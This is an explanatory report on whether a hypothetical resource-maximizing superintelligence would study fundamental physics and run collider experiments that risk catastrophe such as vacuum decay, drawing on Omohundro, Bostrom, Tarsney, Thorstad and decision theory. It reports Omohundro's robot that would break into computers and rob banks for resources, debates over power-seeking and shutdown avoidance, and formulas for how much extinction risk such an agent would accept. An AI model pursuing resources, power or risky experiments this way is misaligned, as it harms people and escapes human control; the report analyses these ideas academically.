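# The value of new fundamental physics to a resource-maximizing AI

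## Why would a resource-maximizing AI want to know more physics?

A resource maximizer is an agent that gets closer to its goal with every additional unit of matter, energy or computation it controls. The one discussed here is a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in reasoning and planning. The question is whether its goal would lead it to study fundamental physics (the laws governing particles, forces and spacetime), and whether that study would lead it to run experiments at ever-higher energies, some of them possibly catastrophic.

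Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve a final one. Resources can be either. An AI whose purpose is to maximize the universe's computing capacity wants computers as a final goal, while an AI that calculates the decimals of pi wants them only as a means, but no number of them is enough. Modest goals can have the same effect. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, though each check adds a little less certainty than the last. If checking uses up nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring the resources to do so.

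It also matters whether the agent has competitors. A singleton is an agent with no serious rival that can decide policy for the whole world. It does not need to rush its research to win an arms race, and nobody can stop it. The agent discussed below is a singleton unless rivals are mentioned.

### Energies, distances and colliders

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt. Chemical reactions release a few eV per molecule, and the fission of a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV. A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other, while detectors around the crossing point record the particles that fly out. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful collider, has reached 13.6 trillion eV per collision.

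Higher energies reveal shorter distances because every particle has a wavelength, which shrinks as its energy grows, and a wave cannot resolve details much smaller than its own length. (An ordinary microscope fails to show atoms for the same reason.) For particles moving at nearly the speed of light, the shortest distance a collision can probe is roughly

d ≈ ħc / E ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁷ metres) ÷ (energy in eV),

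where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. A trillion eV therefore reaches about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, around a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Energy also limits which particles a collision can create, since mass is a form of energy. The Higgs boson has a mass equivalent to about 125 billion eV, and a collision with less energy than that cannot produce one.

In this report, "known physics" means the Core Theory (the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity where gravity is weak) plus the rest of tested general relativity. Physicists expect known physics to fail no later than around the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV per particle, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong. That is nearly a million billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider.

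Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state. Once begun, it would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### From resources to technology

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would share certain "drives", tendencies they act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He restated the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), starting with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to search for moves and money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks if necessary. Omohundro sorts the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

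Knowing more physics could help an AI acquire resources and use them more efficiently. The drive to acquire resources includes exploration, mostly of space, and the development of new ways to use what the agent already has, such as Omohundro's examples of solar and fusion energy. An efficiency improvement takes resources to discover and install only once, but its benefits continue for as long as the system lasts, so an early improvement is worth more than a late one. By this reasoning, an agent that expects to operate for billions of years has a reason to do its research near the beginning.

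Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each part of itself adds the same expected benefit. An agent following this principle would fund physics research only until another unit would add more expected benefit elsewhere, such as in probes or power plants, so physics may not get a large share.

Bostrom generalized the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. These include self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement (better reasoning and more information), technological perfection (more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values) and resource acquisition. The last two reinforce each other. An agent that can build self-replicating spacecraft can colonize a large part of the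 observable universe with one successful launch, and the value of the resources it collects depends on how well its technology can use them.

Bostrom adds that this expansion has an end, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate that carries distant regions permanently out of reach. A resource maximizer therefore has a special interest in physics. Since the supply of matter is finite, it can raise its total only by wasting less, getting more out of each kilogram, or finding that the limit is further out than it thought.

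According to Bostrom, an agent that doesn't value understanding for its own sake has no use for information that will never change its decisions. Acquiring and keeping information also takes time, effort and storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

For technology he is more specific. In a note that later discussions seldom take up (note 16 of the paper), he lists reasons why a singleton might decline to develop a technological capability:

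- It foresees no use for the capability.
- Development costs too much for the expected benefit, which includes the case of an agent that heavily discounts the future.
- One of its final values requires it to stay away from that line of development.
- It doubts its own stability, and the technology could help a rebellion or make a collapse worse.
- It has made a binding commitment not to proceed.

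He also points out that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. The items on use and cost matter most for particle physics. A resource maximizer with no other values would have no taboo against colliders, but it could well conclude that a new particle that lasts a tiny fraction of a second is useless for building computers.

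### What new physics could supply

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom extends the argument to particle accelerators in these works, though Bostrom notes that a superintelligence's plans might exploit "as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena". Their categories suggest several possible uses for such phenomena.

The obvious reason is to get more energy from the same matter. The fusion of hydrogen into helium, which powers the Sun, releases less than 1 percent of the energy contained in the fuel's mass. A new process that released much more, without requiring too much equipment, would multiply the energy the AI could get from every star it controlled. New physics could also improve computers. Present-day chips move electrons through solids, and an unknown particle or state of matter might store more information in a given volume, or process it faster or with less heat.

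New physics might also reveal exploits, which are effects that let the agent do things its current theories forbid or do not mention. Faster-than-light travel would be the most valuable to a resource maximizer, because the speed of light limits the size of the region it can colonize. There is no evidence that any such effect exists, but the agent has reason to look because it cannot be certain that none does, and the benefit would be very large.

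A resource-maximizing AI would also want to learn physics to protect what it already has. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spend surplus resources on ever more robust safeguards, and adds that the possibility of other powerful agents complicates its reasoning in ways nobody fully understands yet. An agent that suspects a rival civilization exists in the galaxy would want to know which weapons the laws of physics allow. Natural threats such as vacuum decay matter too. Omohundro expects agents to protect themselves by scattering copies, because damage is usually confined to one place, but vacuum decay would spread and destroy every copy in the region it eventually reached. The agent therefore has good reason to find out whether its vacuum is stable, and to avoid experiments that might disturb it.

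The agent may also need physics to learn what its own goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, and its new model of the world may contain nothing that the old goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. The agent cannot make plans until it resolves the crisis.

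De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model. The agent looks for a mapping from new states to old ones that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible, then scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to. In his toy example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best mapping his program found matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the old middle ones, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. He describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and adding a fifth position changes the agent's model much less than quantum mechanics would.

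In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) uses the same difficulty to challenge Omohundro and Bostrom, who hold that an agent will want both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goals. Tegmark doubts that an agent can always do both, because a better model may show that its goal is undefined. An AI told to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven, for example, would have no obvious next step if it discovered that there are no souls. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines Tegmark's challenge alongside three others and judges the criticisms "far from conclusive". Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

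A resource maximizer ought to be less exposed to the challenge than most agents. Tegmark holds that goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are the only ones we can now program that are sure to stay well defined as the AI grows more intelligent. That seems too confident. De Blanc's example is a physical quantity, and even energy can be ill defined, since general relativity has no generally accepted definition of the total energy of an expanding universe. If two candidate theories differ on what counts as a unit of the thing to be maximized, and the agent would build different machines under each, it has a practical reason to find out which is right.

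### The argument as a chain

Put together, the case for ever-higher energies runs as follows.

1. The agent's goal calls for more resources, so it wants better technology for acquiring and using them.
2. Beyond some point, better technology requires physics that the agent does not know.
3. The agent can learn that physics only, or most cheaply, by running collisions at higher energies than before.
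4. The expected benefit outweighs the cost of the experiments, including any chance that one of them destroys everything.

The objections apply to different steps of the argument. Doubts about instrumental convergence, and Bostrom's remark that a singleton may foresee no use for a capability, challenge the step from the agent's goal to wanting technology. Someone who thinks known physics already covers everything an engineer could ever manipulate will accept that the agent wants technology but deny that it needs new laws. Others may grant the need for new laws but expect theory, simulation or telescopes to supply them without a collider. The expense and danger of the experiments affect only the final judgment of whether they are worth running. Tegmark's challenge instead concerns whether the agent would keep its original goal after learning the new physics.

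### How strong is instrumental convergence?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that technology and resources would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, but most people sensibly do not try to become one because trying takes time and is likely to fail.

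To test the second claim, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In any single choice between two options, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, or with choices in sequence, the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or open up more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards technology, cognitive enhancement or resources. The preference for leaving less to chance counts somewhat against enhancement, because its results are hard to predict, and seems to count against an experiment with an unforeseeable outcome for the same reason.

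The preference for later choices does not protect an agent from danger either. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise returns it to the same choice. Most possible plans begin with roulette because more decisions follow it, so an agent with random desires that chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. This result depends on the desires being random, and a resource maximizer's are not. It collects nothing if it dies, so it would play only if the later rounds offered enough resources to make up for the risk.

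In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that whether acquiring resources "promotes" a goal always depends on the alternative. He considers several fixed baselines, such as the agent's doing nothing, and finds counterexamples to each. He concludes that doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if success is more probable given the first than given the second. Gathering extreme quantities of resources may then promote a goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with pursuing the goal directly. He also suspects that any convergent reasons of this kind are very weak. By the same reasoning, the benefit of a larger collider must be measured against the best other use of the same steel and power.

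David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for catastrophe rely on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without always obliterating their competitors, and write that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

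Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. He imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents should then enter this network. If that is absurd, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so we learn little from the theorem unless the agent's training could easily have produced those other values.

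Thorstad's evidence that training will produce better values is weaker. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the trials. This shows that a model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it doesn't show what an autonomous agent would do.

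All three critics ask what to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown or mixed. A resource maximizer is a narrower case because it wants resources by definition, and its goal includes nothing like Thorstad's respect for the law. Their arguments therefore give us more reason to doubt that such an agent will exist than to expect it to act differently if it did. The exceptions are Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing and Sharadin's insistence on alternatives, which apply to any agent with limited resources.

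Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful defence of convergence, though a limited one. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This is closely related to Good's theorem, which states that free information never lowers expected utility. All-purpose resources such as energy and computing power plausibly widen the range, although Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

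Real options rarely line up so neatly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1 in 4, with the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with all the others prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out completely. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Ranking one position as more powerful therefore can't predict both agents' preferences, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could. On his account, convergence is true but often doesn't predict which option an agent will prefer.

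The details of an agent's goal matter much less to whether it would seek power when absolute or near-absolute power is within its reach, because almost every goal favours that position over almost any other. Such power means the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A singleton is the obvious candidate for such an agent.

Tarsney also considers an agent that must choose between a secure position and a gamble. The gamble has some probability *p* of an outcome the agent dislikes, and otherwise leaves the agent more powerful. If the added power extends the agent's options in every direction, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will take the gamble when *p* is small enough. How small *p* must be depends on how much the agent expects to gain. A dangerous physics experiment has the same form, since the agent could lose everything or gain new technology.

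## How is the value of a physics experiment calculated?

Tarsney showed that many agents would accept some risk of a bad outcome in exchange for more power, but how much risk they would accept depends on how much they expect to gain. An agent can calculate the expected gain from a physics experiment by comparing the best result it can expect with the experiment to the best it can expect without it.

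Decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how well it serves the agent's goal. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. The simplest kind of resource maximizer has utility that is linear in resources, so twice the resources are twice as good.

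### The value of information

The value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with a piece of information, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Bostrom uses this definition to explain why agents tend to want knowledge. Suppose an experiment E has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and the agent must choose an action *a*. Then

V(E) = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a),

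where P(eₖ) is the probability of result eₖ, EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has seen that result, and "max" means that the agent takes the best action available.

For example, suppose the agent must decide what kind of power plant to build around its stars. Plants based on known physics will yield 100 units of energy. Plants of another design will yield 150 units if a certain undiscovered process exists, but only 20 if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the process exists. It can't rebuild the plants afterwards.

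| Plan | Process exists (1%) | Process does not exist (99%) | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build standard plants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build new plants | 150 | 20 | 21.3 |
| Run a conclusive experiment, then build | 150 | 100 | 100.5 |

Without the experiment, the agent builds standard plants and gets 100 units. A conclusive experiment lets it build new plants only if they will work, which raises the expected yield to 100.5 units, so the experiment is worth half a unit. Discovering that the new plants work would be worth 50 units, but the agent has only a 1% chance of making that discovery.

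### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an expected-utility maximizer. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on part of it, if both are correctly calculated. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

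The proof is short. Let a* be the action the agent would choose without the experiment. Whatever the result turns out to be, the agent can still choose a*, so the best action given that result is at least as good as a*. Averaging over all the results gives

Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(a* | eₖ) = EU(a*).

The two sides are equal only if a* is still a best choice after every result the agent thinks possible. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. By picking the best regime for each state, the government will raise total income at least as much as it could with any single national regime. The theorem is about expectations, though, and an unlucky agent may still get a misleading result and make a worse decision than it would have made without it.

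Tarsney uses similar reasoning to argue that information is a convergent instrumental goal. He models an experiment as a chance event followed by the choice the agent would otherwise have faced immediately, except that the agent's plans can now depend on the result. An agent with randomly generated goals is therefore at least as likely to accept free information as to decline it, and more likely if the new plans let the agent bring about something it couldn't before. Tarsney admits that information is almost never literally free.

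Philosophers have found counterexamples to Good's theorem, but most of them arise in circumstances that a singleton studying physics is unlikely to meet. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who refuses to learn the villain's name because it would spoil a crime novel, and a chooser whose payoff depends on whether somebody predicted that she would look for evidence. A resource maximizer has no interest in suspense, and a singleton probably has nobody around who can predict it.

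Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which an observer glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. She can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so she bets on an even number and loses. If the hand points at an even number, she bets on an odd one and also loses, so she would do better not to look. The argument depends on her not knowing exactly what evidence she has received. An agent that stores its detector readings as numbers can look them up, so this should rarely be a problem in particle physics.

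### What the theorem leaves out

Information has no value if it can't change a decision. In the power plant example, the agent should build new plants only if the probability that the process exists is above 8/13, or about 62%. Suppose the experiment detects the process 90% of the time if it exists, but gives a false positive 5% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result would raise the probability from 1% to only about 15%. The agent would build standard plants whatever the result, so the experiment has no value.

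Good's result applies only when the information is essentially free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" has to rule out spending time and losing opportunities as well as spending money. In the example, the agent should give up at most about half a unit, even for a perfect experiment.

A dangerous experiment does more than supply information. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's proof assumes that the experiment doesn't change the facts on which the decision depends. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless when he needs it. A collision that might start vacuum decay also breaks the assumption, because the proof requires the agent to be able to choose a* afterwards, and vacuum decay would destroy the agent. Wheeler reports that the standard reply to apparent exceptions is that they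 involve a hidden loss from learning, which the agent should weigh against the benefit of a better choice. For a dangerous experiment, that loss is the chance of total loss multiplied by everything the agent would otherwise have achieved.

An agent that explores without weighing the risk of destruction will eventually destroy itself if it can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently give up on an action, because in some possible environment one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions with a fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, it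 will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, unless its real environment offers near-maximal rewards forever.

An expected-utility maximizer doesn't have to meet such a guarantee, and it may stop exploring. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent thinks an unfamiliar action is equally likely to start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or to never give any. Trying the unfamiliar action at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls below 1%, and another attempt would lower its expected score. In this example, the agent loses only a reward by exploring. If exploring also risked destruction, the agent would have even less reason to continue.

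### How much to spend on physics

An experiment can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of resources, if the agent has something better to do with them. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derives his resource balance principle from the example of two computer programs that share a fixed amount of memory, S. Each program runs faster with more memory, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. If one program would gain more from the next unit than the other, the agent should move memory to it. When one program has *x* units and the other has S − x, the best division satisfies

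f₁′(x) = f₂′(S − x),

where f₁′ and f₂′ are the improvements that one more unit of memory would bring. The same rule applies to any resource an agent can divide, and Omohundro extends it to the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs.

Suppose spending *x* units on physics adds 4√x units to the agent's eventual total, while spending *x* units on space probes adds 10√x. An agent with 116 units should spend 16 on physics and 100 on probes, because another unit would then add about half a unit in either place. The agent should also count the time it spends deciding. Omohundro argues that this doesn't lead to endless planning about planning, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thought.

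Research doesn't always have diminishing returns, however. Half of a collider's ring produces no collisions, and an experiment too weak to change a decision by itself may be useful combined with another. In the power plant example, a single experiment with a 5% rate of false alarms was worthless. Two of them, with unrelated errors, are worth about 0.2 units together, because two positive results would raise the probability that the process exists to about 77%, enough to justify the new plants. In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove more generally that if no result from one source of information would change the agent's decision, consulting that source can't lower the value of another and may raise it.

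An agent deciding whether to build a collider should therefore compare the whole project with the best other use of the same resources, rather than looking only at what the first unit of spending would add.

### The break-even risk

The agent can now compare the costs and benefits of a dangerous experiment in a single formula. Suppose that its utility is linear in resources, and let R be the total it expects to get from now on using known physics. The calculation needs four more numbers:

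- *c* is the cost of the experiment, as a share of R.
- *r* is the probability that the experiment causes total loss.
- *q* is the probability of a usable discovery, if the agent survives.
- *g* is the gain factor, the proportion by which the discovery would raise the agent's total above what known physics allows.

Paying for the experiment leaves the agent with (1 − c)R. With probability *r* it then loses everything. If it survives, it has a probability *q* of multiplying its total by 1 + g, and otherwise its total stays the same. The average multiplier for a surviving agent is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 + g), which simplifies to 1 + qg. The expected total with the experiment is therefore

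(1 − r)(1 − c)(1 + qg)R.

The experiment is worth running if this is greater than R, which means that

(1 − r)(1 − c)(1 + qg) > 1.

The break-even risk is the value of *r* at which the two sides are equal:

r* = 1 − 1 / [(1 − c)(1 + qg)].

When the quantities are small, this is roughly qg − c, the expected gain minus the cost. If several discoveries of different sizes are possible, the agent can multiply each discovery's probability by its gain factor and use the sum of these products in place of qg.

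Take an experiment with a 1% chance of a discovery that would raise the agent's total by half, at a cost of 0.1% of everything it would otherwise get. Then q = 0.01, g = 0.5 and c = 0.001, so

(1 − c)(1 + qg) = 0.999 × 1.005 ≈ 1.004,

and the break-even risk is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. The agent would run the experiment if it thought the chance of total loss was 1 in 1,000, but not if it thought the chance was 1 in 100.

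These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody knows the gain factor of a discovery that hasn't been made, and the resources an experiment needs depend on the size of the accelerator. The agent should value those resources by what they would eventually have become, not by their size when it uses them. For example, diverting material from the first self-replicating probes could reduce the agent's final resources far more than diverting the same mass after it has finished expanding.

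The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the discovery would double the agent's total instead of raising it by half, the break-even risk rises to about 0.9%. If the chance of a discovery is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected gain is 0.05%, which is less than the resources the experiment uses, so the agent should refuse it even if it is perfectly safe.

The probability of disaster is the agent's own estimate. A 0.4% risk might mean that the experiment's outcome is random, or that the outcome is fixed and the agent is 99.6% sure it is harmless. The formula treats these cases the same, but in the second, a safe way to find out whether the experiment is fatal would be very valuable.

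### When extra resources matter less

The agent's utility may not be linear in resources. If it is bounded, each extra unit of resources eventually adds less utility than the one before. A discovery then adds less utility, but if the agent lost all its resources, it would still lose all the utility it gets from them.

With bounded utility, the agent compares the utilities of the possible totals instead of the totals themselves. Let *x* be its total as a multiple of R, so that x = 1 means everything it could get with known physics. One simple bounded utility function is

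u(x) = x / (x + s),

which is zero when the agent has nothing and approaches 1 as its resources grow. The constant *s* sets how quickly the agent approaches that limit. The agent should run the experiment if

(1 − r) × [(1 − q) · u(1 − c) + q · u((1 − c)(1 + g))] > u(1).

With the same experiment as before, the break-even risks are as follows.

| Utility | Share of maximum utility reached with known physics | Break-even risk |
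|---|---|---|
| Linear | No maximum | 0.40% (1 in 250) |
| Bounded, s = 100 | 1% | 0.39% (1 in 260) |
| Bounded, s = 1 | 50% | 0.15% (1 in 670) |
| Bounded, s = 0.01 | 99% | 0.0023% (1 in 43,000) |

An agent with bounded utility becomes much more cautious only when it is already close to the bound. If known physics takes it only 1% of the way there, it accepts almost as much risk as an agent with linear utility.

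The bound also limits what any discovery could be worth. An agent that can reach 99% of its maximum utility with known physics should never accept more than about a 1% risk, even if the discovery were guaranteed and would give it unlimited resources. If the discovery has only a 1% chance, the risk limit is about 1 in 10,000. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is an extreme case. If it is 99.9999% sure that it has them, no discovery could justify more than a one-in-a-million risk of losing them. An agent with linear utility has no such limit, because a large enough gain factor can outweigh any risk short of certainty.

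The economist Charles Jones finds a similar pattern in a model of human society that weighs higher consumption from AI against the chance that AI causes extinction. If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. In that case, people in the model would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold increase in consumption, according to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly, so that utility is bounded, the risk they would accept is much smaller. The figures apply to people and their consumption, but the result supports the general point that the shape of the utility function can matter as much as the size of the gain.

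Nonlinear utility can also make experiments harder to rank. An agent can measure the value of information by how much it increases expected utility, or by the highest price the agent would pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that these two measures always rank information in the same order across different decisions only if utility is linear. In one example, two departments of a company share a cautious utility function. The first department can take nothing or gamble on an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take $1,000 for certain or gamble on a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For some levels of caution, knowing the outcome of the first gamble in advance adds more expected utility, but the company would pay more to know the outcome of the second. An AI with research stations in many star systems could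 have the same difficulty comparing experiments if each station reported the value of its own.

### When a safer source is available

The agent may be able to learn the same thing safely from theory, simulation or astronomical observation. If so, it should count only what the dangerous experiment would add.

Return to the experiment with a 1% chance of a usable discovery. Suppose that a safe research programme would make the same discovery in 80% of the cases where the collider would. The agent runs the safe programme first and ignores its cost, for simplicity. If the programme succeeds, the collider is unnecessary. If it fails, the chance that the collider will find something falls to about 0.2%:

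0.002 / (1 − 0.008) ≈ 0.00202.

The expected gain is now only slightly larger than the collider's cost, and the break-even risk falls from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 140,000. If the safe programme would make the discovery in 90% of cases, the collider isn't worth building after that programme fails, even if it carries no risk.

This calculation assumes that the two sources answer the same question. Shah and colleagues show how much the overlap matters in an example with three possible states of the world and three possible actions. When both sources help the agent choose between the same two actions, each is worth 2.5 units on its own. Once the agent has consulted one, the expected value of the other falls to about 0.09 units. They prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if some of its results would change the agent's decision. Even then, it may increase that value instead.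 With different starting beliefs in the same example, each source helps with a different choice, and consulting one makes the other 2.25 times as valuable.

Two sources can also overlap on one question and depend on each other for another. Chen and Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes a pair of signals that can each fully answer one question alone but can answer a second only together. Seeing one signal makes the other slightly less valuable if answering the first question is worth slightly more to the agent than answering the second, and slightly more valuable if the reverse is true. Theory and collisions could be related in this way, since either might establish that a new particle exists, but the agent might need both to learn how to build something with it.

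Safe research can therefore make a dangerous experiment more attractive. Suppose a new theory raises the collider's chance of making the discovery from 1% to 10%, without settling whether the discovery is possible. With the same cost and gain factor, an agent with linear utility would then accept up to about a 4.7% risk of losing everything.

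## Is known physics already enough for engineering?

The break-even risk of an experiment depends on how likely the experiment is to produce a usable discovery and how much that discovery would add. If known physics already describes everything an engineer could manipulate, a usable discovery is very unlikely, and no collider is worth building for the technology it might lead to.

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues for a similar view, that physicists already know all the basic laws behind what people encounter in ordinary life, including biology, chemistry and technology. He doesn't claim that they understand how those laws give rise to minds or economies, or that physics is nearly finished. His argument has six steps.

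1. Whatever the laws behind everyday life are, they probably take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with every experiment done under everyday conditions.
3. It could be incomplete in only two ways. The known particles and forces might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be others.
4. If the known ones behaved differently enough to matter, they would violate the basic expectations of effective field theory, and experiments limit this possibility too.
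5. Experiments also show that any additional particles or forces must be too heavy, too weak or too rare to affect everyday objects.
6. Physicists therefore have good reason to think they know these laws completely.

To support the first step, he cites what the physicist Steven Weinberg called a "folk theorem". According to this theorem, any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, contains particles, and distant experiments don't influence each other in it. Nobody has proved this rigorously, but it holds in the candidate theories physicists have examined.

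### Why high-energy physics has so little effect at low energies

An effective field theory is accurate below some energy and absorbs the effects of unknown higher-energy physics into a few measured numbers. In quantum field theory, a field has a value at every point in space, and particles are ripples in fields. To build an effective theory, physicists choose a cutoff energy, Λ, and average over all the ripples with more energy than that. These ripples are too short for any process below the cutoff to resolve. Averaging over them changes the theory's constants, such as masses and charges, which physicists have to measure anyway. It also adds an endless series of extra terms. For a simple field φ, measured in units of energy, the potential energy becomes

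V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …,

where *m* is the mass of the field's particle and the *c*'s are plain numbers that physicists expect to be around 1. From φ⁵ onwards, each term has a power of Λ underneath it, so it becomes negligible when the energies involved are far below Λ. The Core Theory already includes every term that doesn't shrink in this way and is consistent with its symmetries.

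Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a version of this result, the decoupling theorem, in 1975. As *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) summarizes it, apart from shifting the measured constants, a heavy particle changes low-energy processes only by an amount of order p²/M², where *p* is the energy of the process and *M* is the energy equivalent of the particle's mass. An undiscovered particle with a mass of 10¹² eV would change a nuclear reaction at 10⁷ eV by about one part in 10¹⁰, and a chemical reaction at 10 eV by about one part in 10²². A clock accurate to one part in 10¹⁸ could not detect the chemical effect.

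Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay is an early example of a theory whose own equations show where it must fail. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated this as happening at a single point, with a strength given by one measured constant. Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022), in *Bottoms Up*, explain that the theory gives impossible probabilities at collision energies of about 300 billion eV, so something new has to appear at or below that energy. In 1983 physicists found the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force responsible for beta decay. The W has a mass of about 80 billion eV. Fermi's formula approximates the W's effects at low energies, and for a typical beta decay the corrections are less than one part in a billion.

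The W boson appeared at little more than a quarter of the energy where Fermi's theory had to break down, so a theory can fail well before its built-in limit. Carroll therefore sets the cutoff no higher than experiments have reached. He puts it at 10¹¹ eV, well below the total energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, because the many particles inside each proton share that energy. For everyday life he allows up to 10⁹ eV per particle, which is more than enough to cover the nuclear reactions in the Sun.

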